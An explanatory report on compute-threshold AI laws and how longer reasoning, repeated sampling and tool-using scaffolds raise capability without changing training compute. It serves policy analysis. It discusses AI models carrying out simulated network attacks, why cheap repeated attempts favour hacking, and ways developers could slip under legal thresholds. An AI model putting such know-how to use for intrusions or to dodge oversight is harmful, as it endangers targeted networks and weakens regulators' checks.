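# AI laws triggered by training compute, and the capability added by inference compute and agent scaffolding

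## What training-compute triggers count

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains the model by running a program that adjusts these numbers over data until the model's predictions improve, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used this amount to decide which models, or which companies, carry extra safety duties. Such a rule, called a training-compute trigger, covers a model or its developer once the number of operations used in training passes a fixed threshold. A finished model can still gain ability when a user lets it reason for longer or places it inside software that gives it tools, but these gains don't add to the count.

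The two most important training-compute thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26. The EU AI Act uses the lower one, while California's SB 53 and a 2023 US executive order use the higher (Ord 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

| Rule | Operations in training | What the number marks | Status |
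|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Duty to report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 | Duty to report | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties | In force |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10^23 | One sign that a model is general-purpose at all | In force, as guidance |
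| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Developer becomes a "frontier developer" | In force |

### Counting the operations in a training run

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The laws in the table count total FLOP. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second, which is a speed, and the near-identical abbreviations often cause confusion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, so developers run tens of thousands of chips at once.

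In July 2025 the EU's executive arm published the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In an annex, the European Commission gives developers two ways to estimate their total. One starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other starts from the design of the model:

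training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The program first makes a prediction (the forward pass), which uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

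V4-Pro, the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest model of spring 2026, comes close to a legal threshold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes it as a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a small part of its network. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only about 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens in the main training stage, known as pretraining. Using the active parameters, the formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24. That is about a tenth of the American threshold and 3% below the European one.

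The 3% gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, which here gives a range of 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25. The estimate also leaves out the later training stages, which for V4-Pro included fine-tuning on specialist data and reinforcement learning (the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores). Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. V4-Pro could therefore be on either side of the threshold, based on its published figures.

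The choice of parameter count matters far more. With all 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula, the result is 3.2 × 10^26, above every threshold in the table. The Commission offers its formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token, so their total and active counts are the same. For a mixture-of-experts model, the active count matches the arithmetic the chips perform, but the early policies did not say to use it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) lists this omission among several gaps that made the metric easy to manipulate.

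### Running the finished model

Inference is the running of a trained model. It needs only the forward pass, because nobody is adjusting the weights, and so the formula is shorter:

inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens read or written

For V4-Pro, this comes to about 10^11 operations per token. Some newer designs use less compute to read a token than to write one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents DeepSeek's successor model, which activates 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, or 1.6 × 10^10 and 3.2 × 10^10 operations respectively.

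Suppose an office worker needs to file an expense claim for forty receipts. Using the model alone, the worker pastes in the amounts, gets back a table and fills in the form. If the exchange takes 3,000 tokens, V4-Pro uses about 3 × 10^14 operations. The same model can also run in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold opens the folder of receipts and passes the text of the first one to the model. The model outputs an instruction, such as to convert a sum from euros, and the scaffold carries it out in a spreadsheet and returns the result. The loop continues until the form is complete. If the job takes a million tokens, most of them input, it uses about 10^17 operations, some three hundred times as many as the single answer. DeepSeek's newer model would need about a sixth of that if 95% of the tokens were input.

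The weights are the same in both cases, but the system, which includes the model, scaffold, tools and inference budget, differs. Heim and Koessler draw a similar boundary between model and system, with weights and source code on one side and everything else on the other, and note that no common definition exists.

Inference for a single task uses a tiny fraction of the compute used in training. V4-Pro could process about a hundred million of these expense claims before the total matched its pretraining run. Across all users, though, the two formulas imply that a model's inference compute overtakes its pretraining compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), which presents an earlier version of Ord's argument, notes that commercial frontier models apparently do pass this kind of crossover. The figures here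 are per task unless noted, because extra inference adds ability at the level of a single task.

### Inference inside training, and inference after it

Developers also run models while building them, so Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, when a finished model serves a user's request, from inference during training. For inference during training, the developer uses a lot of compute to run a model on a problem, keeps the good results and trains a model on them.

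Ord's clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network could suggest a move without looking ahead, but it played much better when combined with a search procedure that called it thousands of times to explore future moves. DeepMind had two of these combined systems play 25,000 games, trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search. Training had built results from the practice-game searches into the network's weights, but the additional 2,130 points required more compute for search in every game.

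A count of training compute can include inference run during training. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the forward passes that generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count, because the selection needed them all. The exceptions include compute spent on synthetic data that anyone can download, compute spent on safety tests, and the original training of a larger model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. A rule that counted only pretraining would miss most inference during training.

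Training-compute triggers don't count inference at deployment because training has ended by then. The count applies to a set of weights, which don't change however much compute customers use to run the model. No developer could know the amount of inference compute when the model is classified, because it depends on later use.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

These laws grew out of a period when developers improved their models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more data. According to Caputo, this was convenient for regulators because progress was roughly predictable from the inputs, and those inputs, especially advanced chips and electricity, were scarce enough to track. Only a few large companies could afford them, so regulators could anticipate the most capable models by watching those companies.

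Heim and Koessler developed this into the fullest defence of the trigger. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls as training compute rises, and add that models with lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks. Training compute also has administrative advantages over a test of ability. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, when a government may still want to require precautions such as protecting the weights from theft. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to escape the rule will generally get a weaker model. Small firms and universities stay out of scope because they cannot afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations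 and about $70 million for 10^26.

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. For example, capability can jump suddenly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recalls that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic until the skill appeared rather suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Heim and Koessler therefore propose using the threshold as a first filter. A company whose model crosses it would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with 45 million monthly users to assess their risks, though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. *The California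 Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric itself as well as the number.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because the later stages of training used so little. That reason now looks weaker. In 2025, Ord cited a report that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pretraining. On those figures, counting only pretraining would have missed about half of the model's training compute.

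### Hooker's objection

Hooker concluded in July 2024 that compute thresholds, as governments had written them, were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker's main argument is that the relation between compute and risk keeps changing, so a fixed threshold soon stops corresponding to any particular level of risk. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed the older BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among those with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Much of this improvement came from better data and training methods, which a FLOP count does not capture.

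Hooker also pointed out that longer reasoning, picking the best of many attempts, searching through documents and using tools can all raise a model's abilities after training, with little or no addition to its training compute. The harm a product can do also depends on the whole system in which the model sits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the point two years later and finds that current thresholds still do not capture these factors. Hooker listed synthetic data among the uses of compute that thresholds ignored, and the EU guidelines now partly address this by counting the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

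No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and Hooker doubted that anyone could, because researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded the executive order's separate threshold for biology by a factor of six without any clear increase in danger, and a developer could avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Hooker would prefer a threshold that changes each year with the distribution of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures.

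Heim and Koessler replied that this critique neglects the trigger's purpose. Their reply works well for false alarms, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some paperwork and testing. It works less well for missed models, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the tests that were supposed to correct for a crude filter. How much Hooker's objection matters therefore depends on how quickly strong models appear below the threshold.

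DeepSeek's two models suggest how quickly the compute needed for a given ability is falling. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly equals that of V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5 to 10% better on held-out tests. V4.1-Flash trained on 45 trillion tokens. If each token passed through all 16 billion active parameters, pretraining took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half of what V4-Pro needed earlier in the same year. That is fast, but broadly in line with older estimates. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, an ability that took 10^25 operations when the EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024 would take about 10^24 by the end of 2026.

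In principle, legislators can respond to this drift by lowering the compute threshold from time to time, though this would also cover more and smaller developers. Lowering the threshold does much less to address capability added after training, because the same weights, with the same training compute, can perform very differently depending on how long the model runs and what software surrounds it.

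## Longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Two basic methods can improve a model's results without changing its weights. A user can let the model write at length before it gives its final answer, or have it attempt the same task many times and keep one result.

### Longer reasoning

A language model produces its answer one token at a time. It runs a forward pass over the text so far to choose each token, and the software adds that token to the text before the next pass. Each pass takes roughly the same amount of arithmetic, so a model that answers immediately must do all its work in the few passes that produce the answer. If it writes out intermediate steps first, it gets more passes, and the later ones can use the results it has written down.

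When asked for 347 × 86, a model that answers directly has to produce the first digit before it has worked out any part of the product. A model that reasons first can write down 347 × 80 = 27,760 and 347 × 6 = 2,082, then add the two results. It can also reread its steps and correct mistakes. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. At V4-Pro's rate of about 10^11 operations per token, a direct answer of 50 tokens takes about 5 × 10^12 operations, while 20,000 tokens of reasoning take about 2 × 10^15, or 400 times as many.

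People first got models to reason this way by prompting them to. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and switch to a new approach when the current one failed.

OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult exam for American high-school mathematicians. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the compute axis was logarithmic, so each further gain took several times as much compute as the last. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar pattern from a mathematical model that treats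 reasoning as a random walk through skills learned in training. With one answer per question, o1 averaged 74% on the exam, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. A training-compute trigger counts the compute used in reinforcement learning but not the compute used to answer questions.

### Repeated sampling

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next. Each forward pass gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to a wrong answer on one attempt and a right answer on the next. Suppose the model has a probability p of solving a problem on any single attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

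chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each of 100 independent attempts has a 2% chance of success, the probability that they all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the probability of at least one success is about 87%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
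| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model is a hundred times less likely to solve a problem on each attempt, it needs about a hundred times as many attempts. Most benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, mix problems of very different difficulty. Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of problems, so scores tend to rise gradually.

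In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this climb on five sets of maths and programming problems. Two of Meta's Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem in four of the sets. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 made 250 attempts at each problem in the fifth, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real faults reported in public software projects. Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose on all five sets. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

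Repeated sampling could also be the cheaper option. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. Even very weak models improved. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. But repeated sampling can only bring out an ability the weights already contain to some small degree. The eight Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect had seen less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts.

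The formula depends on two conditions. The first is that the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success. This is a reasonable assumption for repeated attempts at a single problem, but it does not hold if p is an average over many problems. Putting DeepSeek-Coder-V2's average of 15.9% into the formula predicts 58% after five attempts and near-certainty after 250, far above the 30% and 56% that Brown and colleagues measured. The model solved some faults easily and others almost never, so after one failed attempt at a fault, the next would probably fail too.

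Attempts can also interfere with one another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 20%, five independent attempts would have about a 67% chance of producing at least one success. But AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On a defended network, a failed first attempt could alert staff and make the second less likely to work.

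The other condition is that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Programmers can run code against tests, and software can check a formal proof. Maths problems without an answer key are harder to check, and the usual methods are to take the most common answer or to have a second model score each attempt. Brown and colleagues tried both with the smaller Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share answered correctly using the best selection method rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Taking the most common answer fails when the correct one appears only a few times in 10,000 attempts.

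OpenAI started with a stronger model and had more success with selection. On the AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised o1's score from 74% to 83%, and a trained scoring function that chose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. OpenAI also entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points with carefully selected submissions and would have averaged 156 with randomly selected ones. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI needed no selection method at that point because the contest's grader identified the programs that worked.

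Hacking usually has a similar check, since an intruder either gets into the system or doesn't. Repeated sampling therefore suits hacking much better than tasks such as medical advice, where a wrong answer can look as good as a right one.

### Extra inference against a larger model

Extra inference compute matters most to a training-compute trigger if it lets a smaller model match a larger one. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested this with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 questions from MATH. They fine-tuned the model to revise its own wrong answers, and separately trained a verifier to score each step of a solution so that a search could follow the most promising steps. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the unaided model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

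The best way to use the extra compute depended on how hard the question was. On easy questions, the model did best by repeatedly revising one answer, because its first attempt was usually close. Harder questions often needed some fresh attempts as well. Snell and colleagues matched ordinary repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256, by choosing the mix of revisions and fresh attempts for each difficulty level.

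They then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once, giving both the same total compute for training and inference combined. The small model takes less compute to train, and the fewer questions it answers over its lifetime, the more of the saved compute it can use on each. Their formula implies that it could use about 260 times its normal compute per question under light use, but only about 16 times under heavy use. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions and under light use, while the larger model generally did better on the hardest questions and under heavy use.

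Light use is the more worrying case for a regulator. As Ord points out, someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need high performance on only a few tasks. They could use a great deal of inference compute on each one, so more models would be good enough. The results for the hardest questions, those the small model almost never solved by itself, are more reassuring because extra inference helped little with them.

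In December 2024 OpenAI and ARC Prize, a foundation that runs an AI reasoning contest, gave a much more expensive demonstration. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model on 100 unpublished puzzles, at two levels of compute:

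| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens in total | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the additional 12 percentage points came from making more attempts, which took about 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one of these puzzles. The preview's costs are estimates that ARC Prize recalculated in December 2025 from the price of a later model, o3-pro. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and it later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version.

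### Token budgets in hacking tests

Exams and puzzles are only loosely related to the harms that AI laws aim to prevent. AISI's hacking tests have since provided the most relevant measurements. AISI varies the token budget, the total number of tokens a model can read and write in one attempt. The model works through a simple scaffold that lets it run commands. When the record of an attempt grows too long for the model to read at once, the software replaces the older part with a summary.

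In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from testing models with token budgets far above the usual limits. Until late 2025, a larger budget had rarely changed a model's score much, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models from November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than normal. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

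An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, far less than o3's puzzles cost. Irregular suggests judging a token budget by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure starts high, because small budgets produce few successes, and falls as the budget grows. It eventually rises again, when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong.

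*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines where scores flatten as models use more tokens. It counts a curve as flat if, at the end of the test, it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 flattened early, apparently because the later steps were too hard for it, while the company's much stronger Mythos Preview flattened because it was already completing most of the attack.

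AISI also converts these results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, the estimated horizon of the best models rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. No model it tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

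The token budget also affects how fast the technology seems to advance. AISI had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months in tests limited to 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. AISI still uses the lower limit to track progress, partly because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons.

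Ord argued in early 2025 that plateaus were the main obstacle to raising a model below the legal threshold to the level of those above it. A user could give a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its normal inference compute, but the model probably couldn't use most of it. Ord also expected developers to push the plateaus back quickly. They have done so in hacking, where the newest models keep improving at compute budgets that would not have helped earlier models.

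### Tasks that gain little

Outside hacking, the gains vary widely. McFadyen and colleagues tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger budgets than other testers typically use. The models could also submit up to 999 answers per attempt and were scored on the best one.

| Benchmark | Subject | Token budget, usual to extended | Average gain (points) |
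|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

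The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the comparison started from the usual token budgets, which were already large. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on these benchmarks rose by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on only twelve problems.

HealthBench is the clearest case of a task that gains little from extra compute. A budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference, and all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and adds little where feedback is weak or absent.

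Feedback also mattered within a single benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit added 25 points when the researchers told it whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. On HealthBench, ten short attempts included a good answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for one long attempt with the same total budget. But a patient would have no grader to pick out the good answer, and models working without a grader often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

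Extra inference may add less in biology than in hacking, because nobody can find out whether a laboratory procedure works just by running it on a computer. Biology may be more like medicine in this respect. AISI's experiments on token budgets did not cover biology, so this is a guess.

Newer models gain less from splitting a fixed budget into many attempts and more from one long attempt. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. The best choice still depends on the model and the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the main methods on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no method was best in every case. For each type of model, though, results from the best available method kept improving as the budget grew.

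### Whether the ranking of models survives

Defenders of training-compute triggers can reply that if the models with the most training compute also gain the most from extra inference, then longer reasoning and repeated sampling mainly increase the lead of models that the law already covers. The trigger would still cover the most dangerous models. This argument extends Heim and Koessler's claim that training compute tracks capability and risk.

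The most direct test of the reply mostly supports it. The test comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In the data behind MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and performance eventually levelled off in every release period. Larger models gained more per token on hard, long tasks, which are closer to the dangerous uses that concern lawmakers, while smaller models gained more on easy tasks.

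AISI's results broadly suggest the same. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally score higher at large budgets, mostly because they solve harder problems and solve them more reliably. But the comparison orders the models by release date, and some newer models, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, didn't use more training compute than older ones. AISI also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

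V4-Pro is a useful test case because its estimated pretraining compute is just below the European threshold. With 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, it fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was behind the best models even then. GLM-5.2, another model with downloadable weights, kept pace with Anthropic's stronger Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether such models lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A full run cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Opus 4.6, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus 4.6 run. The extra attempts would help only if V4-Pro occasionally got past the point where it normally stalls.

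With extra inference, a small model can beat a much larger one on short maths problems. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a 500-question version of MATH, using extra inference guided by a second model that scored its steps. Snell and colleagues similarly found that small models caught up on questions they already had a fair chance of solving. The 2025 result is weak evidence about long tasks, such as a 20-hour network attack.

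Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* gives a stronger counterexample. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the European threshold of 10^25, yet R1 matched o1's reported performance. The threshold would therefore have missed a model that performed about as well as o1. But both models reason at length before they answer, so the case is better evidence that DeepSeek trained efficiently than that extra inference can reverse how two models rank.

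The reply would be weak even if the ranking always held, because a ranking only shows which of two models is more dangerous, while a law with a fixed threshold has to separate models that are dangerous enough to regulate from those that aren't. Extra inference can make a model dangerous enough to regulate without changing its rank. On AISI's shorter hacking tasks, V4-Pro performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the two remained comparable at 50 million. Opus 4.5 was still improving at 50 million tokens, which implies that V4-Pro with the larger budget does better than Opus 4.5 did with the smaller one. At V4-Pro's prices, the larger budget costs about 60 cents per attempt.

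## Tool-using scaffolds around an unchanged model

AISI varied the token budget and ran its models in a simple scaffold. Other researchers have kept the model fixed and changed the scaffold, which many papers call a harness. The people who write a scaffold often have no connection to the company that trained the model.

### One agent run

SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing software bugs, is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) describe in *SWE-agent* how they built it at Princeton University. They ran it mainly with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released about half a year earlier.

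A SWE-agent run starts when a user supplies a bug report and a copy of the program's code. SWE-agent sends these to the model, along with its own instructions and a description of each available command. The model outputs brief reasoning and one command, such as a search for a file. SWE-agent carries out the command and adds the result to the conversation. A search returns at most 50 matches, and if there are more, SWE-agent prompts the model to narrow the search. It shows opened files 100 lines at a time.

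In one of the paper's examples, the model opens a file of 3,093 lines and outputs a replacement for lines 404 to 407. SWE-agent checks the syntax of the new code. If it finds an error, it discards the edit and returns the error message so that the model can try again. Otherwise, it shows the changed lines and calls the model for the next step.

The weights store nothing between calls, so the model's only record of the run is the text SWE-agent sends it each time. SWE-agent keeps the five most recent results in full and cuts each older one to a single line. The run ends when the model submits its changes or the cost reaches $4.

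| Part of the run | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The weights, which produce the reasoning and the commands | OpenAI |
| The instructions, special commands, error messages and rules for shortening the history | The Princeton researchers |
| The operating system's command line and the program under repair | Other programmers |
| The fault report | The user |

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a scaffold for programming, and OpenAI makes the GPT models and Codex. OpenHands, an open project, works with models from many companies. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues list other things a scaffold can do, such as prompting the model to criticise its own work, calling other models, and sampling the model repeatedly.

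Resending the history at every step uses many tokens. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents how the research group runs that software benchmark, notes that token use grows quadratically with the number of calls. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call reads 100,000 tokens, and all hundred calls together read about 5 million. Companies that sell access to models save the intermediate calculations for text a model has already read, so they charge less for the repeated text. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the discounted rate at two such companies as 3% and 29% of the full price.

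### Converting a gain into training compute

A higher score on one benchmark is hard to compare with a higher score on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and someone then improves it with a scaffold or another technique. Let C′ be the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score. Then:

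compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The scaffold LATS explores a tree of possible solutions and tests the code as it goes. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates are 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. On those estimates, the gain from LATS on these problems was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. The estimates also put GPT-3.5 below the European threshold of 10^25 and GPT-4 above it.

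LATS used up to 80 times the compute of a single answer to do this, because it considered five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the scaffold and the extra inference.

Davidson and colleagues surveyed several kinds of improvement and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Some of them change the weights. Toolformer, for example, is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the model's original training compute. Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on maths and factual questions, a gain worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. It showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

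The measure works badly for agents. A model without a scaffold cannot browse the web or run code, however large it is, so C′ cannot be calculated for many agent tasks. The measure can also give implausibly large numbers. On a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4, which used about ten times the training compute of GPT-3.5, scored 15 points higher, while LATS scored 39 points higher than a simpler scaffold. If every tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 points, the gain from LATS is equivalent to using about 400 times the compute (10^(39/15)). Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because the trend rests on two data points.

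### When the scaffold made a large difference

SWE-agent's own tests come closer to isolating the scaffold. Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo on the 300 faults in SWE-bench Lite in three ways:

| Set-up | Faults fixed | Average cost of a fixed fault |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, after a search program has picked out relevant files | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| A loop with an ordinary command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
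| SWE-agent | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The ordinary loop cost eleven times as much as the single answer, so its gain came from some mixture of tools and inference. SWE-agent added another 7 points for only 14% more money, so that gain must be mostly due to its design. Removing its special editing command lowered the score to 10.3%. Extra tools could also lower the score. With a search tool that showed matches one at a time, the model tended to look through every match until it ran out of budget, and it fixed 12.0% of the faults, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

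Large differences persisted with newer models. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 23% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with a scaffold called Agentless. A version of DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's own set-up, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Brand and Denain warn that some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best, so part of such gains may come from repeated sampling.

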